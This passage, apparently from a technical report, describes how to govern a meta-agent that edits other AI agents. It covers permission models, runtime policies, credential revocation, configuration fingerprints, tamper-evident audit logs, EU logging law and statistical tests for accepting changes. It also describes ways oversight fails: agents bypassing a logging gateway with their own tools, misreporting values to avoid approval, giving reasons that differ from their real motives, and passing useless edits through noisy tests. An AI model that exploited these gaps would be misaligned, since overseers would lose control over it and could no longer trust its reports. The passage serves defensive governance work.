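The graph above assumes that the arrows stay where they are, but a meta-agent's job is to change settings, and one change can make another possible. Researchers studying operating systems met this problem fifty years ago. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described a computer system as a table with a row for each actor and a column for each thing it can act on. Each cell holds the actor's rights, such as *read* or *own*. Commands change the table. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, enters or deletes rights, or creates or destroys actors and objects. For instance, the owner of a file can let a friend read it:

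if *own* is in (owner, file), then enter *read* into (friend, file).

A's approval is a command of the same form. If A holds the right to approve access to payroll data, the command enters *read* into the cell for B and payroll.

Harrison and colleagues called a system safe if no sequence of commands can give a particular right to an actor who should not have it. They proved that safety is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine it for every system of this kind. The proof uses the commands to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The table serves as the machine's memory, and an unauthorized actor gains the right exactly when the machine reaches a certain state. An algorithm for safety could therefore determine whether any program reaches a given point, but mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can do that.

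Despite the theorem, an engineer may still be able to prove one particular system safe, as Harrison and colleagues point out. The difficulty also depends on being able to create new actors or objects without limit. If the agents, records and rights are fixed, only finitely many permission tables are possible, and a program could in principle check them all, although each additional possible permission doubles their number. So for this problem, permission to create agents matters more than permission to edit existing ones.

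Restricting the commands can make the question decidable. Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation, though they considered such systems "not terribly realistic". Bishop summarises later results in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*. In a system that never deletes anything, the question is decidable if each command tests for only one right, but not if a command may test for two. It is also decidable if a new actor never has more rights than its creator and no two types of actor can create each other, even through intermediaries. A company could meet these last conditions by letting its meta-agent create service agents with some of the meta-agent's rights and forbidding service agents to create meta-agents.

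The take-grant model goes further and fixes the commands completely. An actor with the *take* right over another can copy the other's rights, and an actor with the *grant* right over another can give it rights that the first actor holds. Actors can also create new objects and give up rights. Whether *x* can ever obtain a right over *y* depends on whether a suitable chain of take and grant connections links *x* to something that already has the right. Bishop reports that the time to check this grows only in proportion to the size of the graph of these connections, however many objects the actors might create. The check has to follow connections in both directions, because two cooperating actors can pass rights backwards along them. The model is crude, because an actor that can grant anything to another can grant it every right the first actor holds.

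Bishop also gives rules for how information can move without any change in rights. Under the rule he calls "post", one actor writes to a place that another reads, as with a mailbox. The advice on Meta's forum travelled this way. Payroll figures could reach the meta-agent the same way if B's staffing reports ended up in a log that the meta-agent reads. Without such a log, the meta-agent could make B read the figures but could not learn them itself.

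These results favour restricting a meta-agent to a short, closed list of edits with fixed effects. A program can compute what happens when the meta-agent sets agent 17's ceiling to $80 or adds a tool from an approved list, but not what happens when it adds a paragraph to a prompt. The check should therefore treat an agent with an edited prompt as able to do anything its tools allow. If the meta-agent can also create agents freely and write new approval rules, the company faces the general problem again and shouldn't expect any program to solve it.

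### Gatekeeping and composition

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, applies this kind of analysis to AI agents. He argues that least privilege is not enough for them, for two reasons. First, an agent with no access to data may still approve another agent's access, as A does (gatekeeping). Second, an agent's reach includes the permissions of agents it can influence (composition). He therefore proposes to limit an agent's autonomy, which he measures over its own permissions and those of every agent it can influence.

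The measure starts with a distance between two different resources, *a* and *b*, in the company's organisational tree:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1).

*D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. *F* is a multiplier between 1 and 2, set by the more sensitive resource. Each level down the tree divides the basic distance by four, so resources in the same team are much closer together than resources in different departments.

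Suppose customer service, IT and personnel are all directly under the company. A's approvals are in an IT register, and payroll belongs to personnel. With *F* = 1.75, the value for legal and audit records in Parisel's example, the distance between the register and payroll is 1.75 × ½ = 0.875.

An arrow from one agent to another requires either that the second reads something the first can write or that the two can send each other messages. If the contact is through a shared resource, the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read must also be at least θ, a threshold the company chooses. With θ = 0.5, the meta-agent has an arrow to A because it writes A's prompt in customer service and A reads access requests in IT. A has an arrow to B because A writes the approvals that B reads, and B also reads payroll.

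An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own permitted actions and those of all the agents its arrows lead to. The meta-agent's own permissions all lie within customer service, where no two resources are more than 0.125 apart at the lowest multiplier. Its effective autonomy spans 0.875, so in this example its reach is seven times as wide as its list of permissions suggests.

Parisel's standard of least autonomy has three parts. No agent's effective autonomy may span more than a set distance, the company must have authorised every arrow, and no two agents may form a dangerous combination. He calls such combinations collusion, although they require no intention on the agents' part:

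- **Authorisation composition:** an agent approves another's access and can also influence that other agent.
- **Decision manipulation:** an agent can influence the agent that approves its access.
- **Cross-domain exposure:** influence connects areas that the company wants to keep apart.

A and B meet the first description, and also the second, because B writes the requests that A decides on. The meta-agent approves nothing and reads no payroll data, so it is part of a dangerous combination only under the third description, which applies if the company wants any two of the areas the meta-agent can reach (customer service, IT and personnel) kept apart. Whether or not it does, a span limit of 0.5, which Parisel uses in his example, would catch the meta-agent. His example, an invented firm with ten agents, also contains two dangerous pairs in which each agent stays under the limit, so a review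 of one agent at a time would pass all four agents.

The calculation compares at most *n*(*n* − 1)*m*² pairs of actions for *n* agents with *m* actions each. For the meta-agent and its 40 service agents, with 20 actions each, that is 656,000 pairs, few enough for a computer to check again after every edit.

Preparing the inputs takes more work, because somebody has to draw the tree, rate the resources and record which approvals give access to which data. Parisel has not tested the method on a real system. His distance measure ignores what an agent does with a resource, so reading a file and deleting it are zero distance apart. The model also leaves out time, conditional approvals and delays in revoking access.

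The threshold θ is also hard to choose. The formula compares what one agent writes with what the next one reads. If an agent reads in one department and writes in another, the distance between the two counts towards neither the link into that agent nor the link out of it. A chain through several such agents can therefore cross the whole company and still fall below the threshold at every link. Setting θ to zero keeps every link, but then almost every service agent appears to reach payroll data, because each writes logs that the meta-agent reads. For a company with a meta-agent, the most useful result is probably the much shorter list of approvers whose decisions the meta-agent can influence.

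### Permitted steps that form a forbidden path

Parisel's method examines permissions before the agents run, while *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) examines the steps that agents take. An agent may be allowed to read a customer database and to send emails, but reading the database and then emailing an outsider could leak data. Ordinary access control depends only on who is acting and the type of action, so it can allow both steps or forbid one of them altogether, but it can't forbid just the sequence.

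Kaptein and colleagues instead define a policy as a function

π(*a*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → [0, 1],

where *a* is the agent, *P* the steps it has taken so far in the task, *s* the step it proposes next, and Σ a shared record of relevant facts about all the agents. The output is the probability that the proposed step breaks the policy. Access control is the special case that ignores *P* and Σ. The function must always give the same output for the same inputs, so that an auditor can later reproduce the decision.

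The shared record is necessary because a forbidden path can involve several agents. In their example, a bank has one agent that advises clients and another that trades, and the two sides must not share information about pending deals. The advising agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. The trading agent's reply may contain related information, which the advising agent would then hold alongside the restricted data. Neither agent would have broken a rule on its own, but software that can see both histories can stop the delegation before it happens.

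The payroll case is harder because *P* covers a single task. The meta-agent may have edited A's prompt three weeks before B asked for access, so the edit appears in neither A's nor B's current path. The shared record that Kaptein and colleagues describe tracks active tasks, so the company would have to add a lasting entry showing that the meta-agent was the last to change A's prompt, and when. A policy could then hold any payroll approval by A until a person had reviewed the edit.

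With many policies, the combined score can become misleading. The probability that a step breaks at least one of them is

*v* = 1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − πⱼ).

Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, which might block a step that no single policy would stop. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It describes software from Kyvvu, a company two of them are affiliated with. The software's scores are severity ratings that nobody has yet checked against actual violations.

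### Delegation, expiry and revocation

A meta-agent may also delegate part of its authority to another agent, such as a temporary one that analyses last week's claims. Surapani and colleagues warn that context can be lost at each step. The delegating agent may pass on only a summary of the task, and the next agent may call a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the person it is working for. An agent at the end of the chain may have broader or longer-lasting authority than anyone meant to give it.

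Two conditions prevent most of this. Let *g* be a grant of authority and *p* the grant from which it came. Then

rights(*g*) ⊆ rights(*p*),

and *g* is valid at time *t* only if *p* is valid at *t*, *g* has not expired and nobody has revoked *g*. Because every grant depends on the one above it, revoking one grant ends all its descendants. If the security lead withdraws the meta-agent's authority at noon, the temporary agent loses its access to the claims at noon too, even if its own grant runs until six.

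One way to build such grants is with macaroons, credentials that carry their own restrictions. Surapani and colleagues explain that an agent can derive a narrower macaroon for a sub-agent by adding a time limit, a permitted recipient or a maximum number of uses. Newer designs, still early proposals, add evidence of each step in the chain. An expiry date is only a partial safeguard, because a credential may outlast the task it was issued for. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the credential check to consider whether the task is still running and how many steps it has taken.

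Revocation is harder in practice than in the formula. Surapani and colleagues list revoking rights across several steps of delegation as an open problem. Because chains can branch and merge, an agent may hold the same right from two sources, and withdrawing one grant should leave the other intact. The services that accept the credentials also have to learn of the withdrawal quickly.

Under least privilege, the meta-agent doesn't hold the payment tool. A strict reading of the rule that nobody passes on more than they hold would therefore mean it could never create an agent that pays refunds. The company can resolve this by letting the meta-agent draft the new agent and having a person grant the payment tool.

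The rule doesn't cover approvals. A can't read payroll data, but its approval lets B read it, so B gets a right that neither A nor the meta-agent ever held. The company could prevent this by giving A a fixed list of records it may approve access to and leaving payroll off the list. Withdrawing the meta-agent's authority doesn't undo A's past approvals either. B keeps its access unless the company has linked that access to the version of A that approved it.

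### Credentials tied to a configuration

Linking access to a version of an agent requires a reliable way to identify versions. Kaptein and colleagues use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file and that changes if the file does. When the company registers an agent, it stores the fingerprint of the agent's definition. At the start of each task, the software recomputes the fingerprint and refuses to start the agent if it doesn't match the stored one, so the company must register the agent again after any change to its definition.

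Kaptein and colleagues intend this comparison to detect agents that modify themselves. It also works for changes made by a meta-agent, because it doesn't depend on who made the change. The company can also put the fingerprint into the agent's credentials, so that the payment tool rejects any version of agent 17 that nobody has authorised. Surapani and colleagues likewise list a changed prompt or model as a reason to revoke a credential. They would require fresh approval when an agent gains a tool, since an agent approved to read calendars might otherwise end up making payments.

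The fingerprint covers only what is in the file. If the operator of an outside tool changes what the tool does, the file and its fingerprint stay the same. A check at the start of each task also misses changes made during a long one.

When every edit suspends a grant, the main drawback is the number of renewals. If the company adopted all 120 of the meta-agent's weekly proposals and each renewal took a supervisor five minutes, renewals would take ten hours a week. Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent requests tire people and lead them to give broad, standing approvals, which defeats the purpose. The fingerprint also changes with any edit, so correcting a comma requires a renewal just as adding a payment tool does.

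The company can reduce the burden of renewals by computing two fingerprints for each agent. The first covers the agent's scope and enforcement settings, tools and choice of model. A change to this fingerprint suspends the agent's credentials until a person renews them. The second covers the whole configuration and only identifies the version. Most prompt changes would then need the supervisor's ordinary approval but no renewal.

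The strict fingerprint should cover the prompt of any agent that approves access, and the credentials of the agents it admits should depend on that fingerprint. Any edit to A's prompt would then suspend B's access to payroll data. The meta-agent averages three proposals per agent each week, so B could lose its access several times a month. Taking A off the meta-agent's list would be far less trouble.

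## Recording changes so that they can be checked

A fingerprint can show that agent 17 no longer runs the configuration somebody approved, but not who changed it, why, or which configuration to restore. To find that out, the company needs an audit trail, which records who changed what, when, why and with whose approval.

### What a change record contains

Here is a full record of the change that raised agent 17's refund ceiling. All the details are fictional.

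| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Head of refunds: "Reduce avoidable handovers to staff" | The company's task list |
| Proposer | Meta-agent, version 12, on 2 March 2026 | The credential behind the proposal |
| Agents affected | Agent 17 | The configuration service |
| Old value | Refund ceiling $50 | Agent 17's saved file before the change |
| New value | Refund ceiling $80 | Agent 17's saved file after the change |
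| Stated reason | "Agent 17 hands over claims it could settle. Risk: customers may start claiming $79." | The meta-agent |
| Evidence | Numbers of the 31 claims handed over from 23 February to 1 March; results of the old and new configurations on the same past claims | The claims database and the test program |
| Automatic check | Passed: below the $100 limit, rules version 4 | The write-time check |
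| Approver | Supervisor in the refunds team, 3 March, 10:12 | The supervisor's own login |
| Time of effect | One in ten conversations from 4 March; all from 18 March | The program that loads configurations |
| Version to restore | Agent 17, version 41, with its fingerprint | The store of old configurations |

Only the stated reason is in the meta-agent's own words. Software outside the meta-agent, or a person, supplies everything else.

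The change record needs separate fields for the requester and the proposer. The head of refunds asked for fewer handovers, and the meta-agent chose a higher ceiling to achieve that. If the change turns out badly, the company will want to know whether somebody asked for it or the meta-agent chose it to meet a general objective.

A change may also take effect later than when the agent saves it. In the version of Dispach that Hossain and Mahmud tested, saved changes took effect only when the agent next started. An auditor who relied on the save time could blame a new refund limit for refunds that the agent paid under the old one.

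The record also has to identify a whole configuration, because the old value alone isn't enough to undo a change. Suppose the meta-agent raised agent 17's refund ceiling from $50 to $80 and later reworded the agent's prompt to mention the new ceiling. Restoring only the $50 ceiling would leave an agent that promises refunds it can't pay.

Refused proposals need records too. A log of only successful changes would have omitted every attempt that Dispach's write-time check blocked. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a governance framework that logs whether a person approved, modified or denied each high-impact action. The framework, which has not yet been tested, also keeps every version of the rules.

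*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a similar record for everything an agent does, including routine tool calls. It adds the versions of the agent's code and tools, the text the approver saw on screen, and, when one agent delegates to another, a link to the entry in the first agent's log. It also calls for the approver's digital signature on the specific action, because anyone who can write to a log can type a supervisor's name.

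Separate fields make the log much easier to search. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, queries on fields returned only relevant events. With plain text searches, about one result in 77 was relevant for questions about safety checks, and one in 13 for questions about delegation. The workloads were synthetic, but a company with 120 proposals a week would have the same problem.

### Capturing the record outside the agent

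An agent that reports its own actions can leave some out, invent others or describe them wrongly. In *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents*, Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues (2026) therefore want the surrounding infrastructure to do the recording. They work for Redpanda, and the paper presents the company's product. "Out-of-band" means that the information travels along a path the agent cannot read or write to. In practice, a gateway between the agent and its tools copies each call as it passes.

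Fixed configuration determines how such a path behaves, so no model has to interpret a rule. The path also continues across different systems and agents, so an auditor can follow one task from start to finish.

Akidau and colleagues demonstrate this with three agents that manage clients' investments. One researches the market, one recommends trades and one places the orders. The agents communicate only through message channels, and the platform attaches a tracking label to every message. The resulting trace runs from the first research query through any human approval to the broker's confirmation, and no agent can drop a step from it.

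The agents still supply the content of the messages, however. In the demonstration, the platform compares the recommending agent's own estimate of a trade's value with a set limit, and trades above the limit wait for a person's approval. Akidau and colleagues say that an agent can't avoid approval by misreporting the value, because the comparison takes place after the agent has finished. But unless the platform also calculates the value itself, an estimate that is too low could let a large trade through without approval.

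The same mistake is possible with agent 17. If the recording software copied the old and new ceilings from the meta-agent's proposal, the record might be wrong even though it would be safe from later tampering. The software should read both values from the saved file, as Hossain and Mahmud did in their study. Dispach now does something similar in ordinary use. When a reply includes a claim that something was saved, the program compares the claim with the recorded effects of that turn.

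A gateway that authorises and logs tool calls can record only the calls that pass through it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested one that runs on a separate machine. When two agent programs kept their own shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway, so the gateway had no record of it.

The company can close most of this gap with two rules. First, the service that writes configuration files saves a change only after a record of it is in the log. Second, a program computes the fingerprints of all 40 saved configurations every night and looks them up in the log. If a fingerprint has no matching record, somebody has changed the file by another route.

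Akidau and colleagues have shown that the design can be built, but they have not yet measured its cost or the delay it adds. The design protects the log from agents but assumes that the platform and its administrators are trustworthy, so an administrator could still alter the log.

### A chain of three records

A hash chain makes such alterations visible. Each record's hash, or fingerprint, also covers the hash of the record before. If *r*ᵢ is record *i* and ∥ means "joined to", then

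*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ∥ *r*ᵢ).

Real systems compute H with a standard function such as SHA-256, which is too laborious to work out by hand. A simplified version could multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new refund ceiling and keep the last three digits. Suppose the log holds three changes, to agents 17, 22 and 5.

| Record | New ceiling | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
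| 1 (agent 17) | $80 | 000 | 7 × 0 + 80 = 80 | 080 |
| 2 (agent 22) | $60 | 080 | 7 × 80 + 60 = 620 | 620 |
| 3 (agent 5) | $75 | 620 | 7 × 620 + 75 = 4,415 | 415 |

Now somebody changes the $60 in record 2 to $90. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 650, but the stored hash is 620. The forger can replace that hash with 650, but record 3 still contains 620 as the previous hash. To make the chain consistent again, the forger has to rewrite record 3, whose hash becomes 625, and then every record after it.

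The toy rule is easy to get around, since a ceiling of $1,060 in record 2 would also produce 620. With SHA-256, finding a different record that gives the same hash is practically impossible.

But a computer can quickly rewrite the rest of the chain. Deleting the end is easier still, because records 1 and 2 form a valid chain without record 3. To detect either change, somebody outside the system has to keep a copy of the latest hash. If the finance director has a note that reads "record 3, hash 415", neither a rewritten log that ends in 625 nor a shortened one that ends at record 2 will match it.

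The time between outside copies determines how much recent history a forger could change unnoticed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes defences for robots controlled by language models, suggests a copy after every privileged action where the risk is high. One copy at the end of each mission may be enough for a simulator. With 120 changes a week, a weekly copy would leave up to 120 records exposed. The company could instead send the latest hash out after each approval.

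The copy also has to be out of reach of the people who run the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an operator that keeps an append-only log within its own systems still has to be trusted. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Two cooperating organisations can agree on an outside timestamping service or a public log. A public blockchain becomes worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on anyone to trust. For the company's refund ceilings, write-once storage under the finance director's control would be enough.

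In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, their full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. It also detected every attempt to show different versions of the log to different people. These results follow largely from the mathematics. They don't show that every event reached the log, which the system does not guarantee. If an attacker takes over the computer that writes the log, new entries may be false from the start, and the chain protects only the older ones.

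### What a complete log can still miss

Even if the log is complete and unaltered, the reason recorded for a change may not be the real one. A meta-agent scored on conversations settled without staff might write that a higher ceiling saves customers time. That could be true without having influenced its choice.

A log of the model's reasoning would not settle the question, since that text is also the model's own account. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their records for other reasons: it varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. A reviewer can instead check the evidence by recounting the 31 claims, and should also ask who chose the week. If the meta-agent is allowed to pick any week, accurate figures can still mislead, so fixed code should select it.

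Some effects appear only across many changes. If the meta-agent raised all 40 ceilings by $5 a month for six months, the log would hold 240 small changes, each with a valid approval, and a ceiling that started at $50 would end at $80. A program can find this pattern by adding up the differences between old and new values, but it can't do the same for 240 prompt edits that each make it slightly harder to ask for a person.

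A fault in the software between the agent and the model may also not appear in the log. Hossain and Mahmud found one in Dispach that was not visible in their transcripts. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the software must resend the conversation with each call. Dispach built each request from fixed instructions, the history and the user's current message, in that order. As the agent worked, Dispach added its tool calls and their results to the history, so from the second request of a turn onwards, the user's message came after the actions the model had taken in response to it.

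Suppose agent 17 ran on software with this defect and a customer asked about a broken lamp. On the first call, the model would receive the question in the right place and look up the order. On the second call, it would receive the lookup result before the question, as if the customer had asked afterwards. The model might then look up the order again.

Hossain and Mahmud found the defect when they sent Dispach's traffic through a logging proxy, a program that copies each request on its way to the model. With the defect present, Claude Sonnet 5.5 said in 23 of 36 replies that the change had been made before the user asked for it. Claude Haiku 5.5 said so in 4 of 36, and gpt-5.6-luna never mentioned the order of events. These replies were wrong about what had happened but consistent with what the models had received. An auditor with only the transcript could easily have attributed them to model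 error.

The same defect appeared in a separate benchmark when models repeated calls they had already completed. In October 2026 the developers corrected the order and changed four default settings. In 500 runs before these changes and 500 after, one model's pass rate rose from 70% to 94% and another's from 50% to 91%. Nobody has isolated how much of the gain came from the order alone. Hossain and Mahmud say that the counts that depend on later calls may change when they repeat their study with the corrected software.

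Their study had no meta-agent, but a meta-agent could make such a fault harder to find. If all 40 service agents ran on the same software, the meta-agent would see in their logs that they often look up orders twice. It might add "never look up an order twice" to each prompt. The records would contain accurate evidence and a sensible reason for every edit, but the fault would still be there. The company therefore needs copies of some requests as the model receives them, and the software's version number in each record so it can tell which conversations a fault affected.

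### Which logs European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial modifications to the system, and events that the provider and user need for monitoring. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must also include at least the time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

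According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use such systems (deployers) must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Article 19, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same six-month minimum for providers.

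These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A company whose meta-agent proposes over 6,000 small changes a year would need good records to argue that the design had not changed significantly.

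The unofficial copy of *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu does not list paying refunds for damaged parcels as a high-risk use. Agent B, which prepares staffing reports, could be covered if the company used it to evaluate employees or to assign work according to their behaviour. The list also includes emotion recognition, so if the meta-agent gave a service agent a tool that infers anger from a caller's voice, that change alone could make the agent a high-risk system. Somebody with legal knowledge should therefore review the list of approved tools before the meta-agent can choose from it.

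Article 12 doesn't require a stated reason, an approver's name or a hash chain for ordinary configuration changes. Six months is also short for an audit trail, because the last good configuration may be older. The company should keep a change record as long as the change is in force and for some time afterwards.

### Privacy and storage

Change records take up little space. If each of the 120 weekly proposals produced five log entries, the log would gain 31,200 entries a year. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes per entry, so a year's entries would take up about 16 megabytes, not counting the evidence itself. The full system added about 48 microseconds per event, which no customer would notice.

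Copies of the traffic are much larger. In Hossain and Mahmud's pilot, Claude Haiku 5.5 read and wrote about 6,800 tokens (short pieces of text) in an average case, or roughly 27 kilobytes. If the 40 agents held a total of 4,000 such conversations a day, a full copy would take up about 40 gigabytes a year. That is still cheap to store, but the archive would contain customers' names, orders and complaints, which anyone who broke in could read.

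A sample would greatly reduce this risk. The ordering defect affected every request after the first call of a turn, so a handful of raw conversations would have been enough to find it. The company could copy one conversation in a hundred, raise that share for a few days after each software update, and delete the copies after a few weeks. The sample might miss rare faults, but that is a reasonable trade-off for not keeping a second copy of every customer's conversations.

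The evidence for a change can also contain personal data. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event and store them separately, so that the chain holds only their hashes and a few basic details such as the time and the tool. Each event has its own key, so an auditor who wants to examine the 31 claims receives 31 keys and can't open anything else. The protection is weaker against a court order or a thief, because the system derives these keys from a single batch key, and whoever obtains it can read the whole batch.

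Customers may also ask the company to delete their data, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody may alter. In Kodathala's design, deletion clears the encrypted contents but leaves the log's rows in place, so the chain stays intact. A hash of short, predictable text can still reveal the text, because anyone can hash likely guesses and compare the results with it. The company should therefore add a long random number to the contents before computing the hash, and delete that number when it deletes the contents.

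If the company deleted the data of several of the 31 customers at their request, a reviewer could no longer confirm the count that justified the $80 ceiling. The company can preserve some of this evidence by storing the amount, week and outcome of each claim separately, without names or messages.

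## Testing a change before it takes effect

The record of agent 17's $80 ceiling cites a test in which the old and new configurations handled the same past claims. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) reports that nearly all self-improving agents keep a change if it raises the score on such a test, and regards this rule as the weak point of the whole loop. A score on a small test set depends partly on luck, so if a meta-agent submits enough useless changes, some will pass.

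In ZayxShawn's experiments, one language model proposed edits to the prompts of small agents that solved school mathematics problems. Edits were kept or rejected based on the agents' scores on 40 problems, which were reused for each decision. Accuracy was then checked on a separate set of 120 problems. When no large improvement was available, the simple rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100% of them did not raise accuracy on the separate set. The weakest agent's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points. The models were tiny by current standards, and only their prompts changed. But the errors came from noisy scores and a reused test set, and a meta-agent with 40 service agents would probably have both.

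The alternative rule in *PACE* tests both configurations on the same problems and counts only those that exactly one of them gets right. The evidence, *E*, starts at 1. The rule multiplies it by 1.5 each time the new configuration is right and by 0.5 each time the old one is, and accepts the change once *E* reaches 20. Eight wins in a row for the new configuration are enough, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6, but a single loss raises the requirement to ten wins. If the new configuration is no better than the old one, the chance that *E* ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs.

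With this rule, the agents accepted fewer than one edit per run when there was little to gain. When ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, they accepted only its removal. The rule can miss small improvements because they may not produce enough evidence before the test problems run out. The 1-in-20 limit also applies to each proposal separately, so errors can still accumulate over a long run.

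### One update, step by step

Alzahrani built an acceptance test into a complete procedure and tried it on simulated investment teams. A team consists of up to six kinds of specialist, such as one that follows market trends and one that looks for flaws in the others' reasoning. It makes a decision every simulated week. Once a month, the meta-agent may replace the team's configuration, in six steps:

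1. **Proposal.** A language model reads the records of earlier configurations and proposes eight candidates. Each makes one edit from a closed list, such as adding a worker, changing a link between two workers or changing one field of a worker's role.
2. **Validity check.** A program rejects any candidate that breaks the rules on permissions or budgets, or whose links form a loop. It returns an error message that the model can learn from.
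3. **Replay.** The current configuration and each candidate work through the same 26 weeks, with the same information, random numbers and tool responses.
4. **Acceptance test.** Code calculates a score for each candidate and accepts the best one if its score exceeds a margin. Candidates that break a hard limit on risk or authority are out, whatever their score.
5. **Trial stage.** The accepted configuration runs with limited authority beside the old one until the next monthly update.
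6. **Rollback.** The old configuration returns if losses during the trial cross a preset threshold, such as a fall of more than 8% from the peak, or if utility drifts by more than 0.03.

The model has to finalize its eight candidates before the replay starts, and it receives the results only after the decision. It therefore can't tailor a candidate to the weeks used in the test.

Giving both configurations the same inputs, as in agent 17's test, keeps evaluators from mistaking an easier period for an improvement. It also makes small improvements easier to detect. If the share of claims that agent 17 settles without help varies by 20 percentage points from week to week, a three-point improvement is hard to see unless both configurations handle the same claims.

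### The acceptance rule

A candidate passes if its mean improvement, minus a penalty for uncertainty, exceeds the margin:

*D̄* − *r* > ε, where *r* = √(2*V* ln(2*n*/δ) / *B*).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *D̄* | Candidate's mean improvement over the current configuration in the replay | 0.045 |
| *r* | Penalty for uncertainty | To be calculated |
| *V* | Variance of the improvement between blocks of weeks | 0.00018 |
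| *n* | Number of candidates in this update | 8 |
| δ | Target rate of false acceptances per update | 0.05 |
| *B* | Estimated number of independent blocks in the replay | 5.8 |
| ε | Margin the candidate has to clear | 0.02 |

The improvement is a difference in utility, which here means the investment return minus penalties for running costs, trading, changes of configuration and minor rule violations, all on a common scale. With Alzahrani's example values, 2*n*/δ is 320 and its natural logarithm is 5.768. The penalty is therefore

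*r* = √(2 × 0.00018 × 5.768 / 5.8) = 0.0189,

and the score is 0.045 − 0.0189 = 0.0261. That is above 0.02, so the candidate enters the trial stage. A candidate with a mean improvement of 0.035 and the same penalty would score 0.0161 and fail, even though it did better than the current configuration in the replay.

The penalty depends on *n* because testing eight candidates gives eight chances for one to score well by luck. If the meta-agent had proposed only one, the penalty would have been 0.0151. Four times as many independent blocks would halve the penalty.

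The formula doesn't provide a statistical guarantee, because the code has to estimate both *V* and *B* from a few blocks of data. Alzahrani proves a theorem about false acceptances, but for a stricter rule. At these settings, one term of that rule would add about 0.45 to the penalty, ten times the improvement in the example, so almost no change would pass. The evidence for the rule he used is therefore the error rates he measured.

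His figures for the accepted candidates are also inconsistent. He gives mean improvements of 0.028 to 0.048 and penalties of 0.014 to 0.032. Even with the smallest penalty, an improvement of 0.028 leaves a score of only 0.014, which is below the margin. At least one of these figures must be wrong or describe something else.

### How often the test was wrong

Alzahrani ran the procedure on 96 streams, each a simulated history of about 122 weeks with about 22 monthly decisions, for a total of 2,112 decisions. He counts a false acceptance (which he calls a "false promotion") when the test accepts a candidate whose true mean improvement is no larger than the margin of 0.02. Accepting a candidate that improves utility by 0.01 is therefore a false acceptance, even though the candidate does some good. He estimated each candidate's true improvement from 50 further simulations and counted close calls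 as false acceptances. He describes the false acceptances as near-neutral changes.

| Version of the procedure | False acceptances, as a share of all decisions |
|---|---|
| Full procedure | 3.4% |
| Full procedure, with fresh replay data for every decision | 4.8% |
| Without paired replay | 6.1% |
| Without the correction for several candidates | 8.4% |

The second row comes from what he calls a sealed rerun. In the main runs, each 26-week replay began a month after the one before, so successive tests shared most of their data and later proposals could draw on earlier results. The sealed rerun removed this overlap. Its rate of 4.8% is just below the 5% target and is the more cautious figure to plan with.

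False acceptances make up a larger share of the accepted changes, which are what a reviewer sees, than of all decisions. The procedure kept the current configuration in 42% of decisions. Of the roughly 1,225 changes it accepted, about 72 (5.9%) were false acceptances. Only about eight accepted changes lowered the utility that the test measures, and about 25 lowered a fuller measure that also counts the risk of large losses, which the test leaves out.

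The test also rejected some good candidates. In one stream, a small team that ranked among the best missed the margin by 0.002, so the test rejected it. In 14 of the 96 streams, a fixed set of hand-written rules did better than the whole procedure, mostly during long periods when the losses from adapting outweighed the gains.

The quality of the proposals made little difference to the rate of false acceptances. When Alzahrani replaced the language model with a program that proposed random edits, the rate went from 3.4% to 3.2%, while utility fell from 0.48 to 0.38. This supports keeping the test separate from the meta-agent, since with a weak proposer the company then gets fewer improvements, but not many more bad changes get through. However, none of the proposers he compared deliberately looked for weaknesses in the test.

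### How errors add up

A low error rate per decision can still mean that most streams contain an error. If errors occurred independently at 3.4%, the chance of at least one in 22 decisions would be

1 − (1 − 0.034)²² ≈ 0.53.

If the roughly 72 false acceptances had been spread at random across the 96 streams, about 53% of streams would have had at least one. Alzahrani reports 11.4%, or about 11 streams, which is an average of six or seven false acceptances in each. The errors therefore seem to cluster in a few streams. He doesn't explain why in his appendices, and he has not yet released the exact counts.

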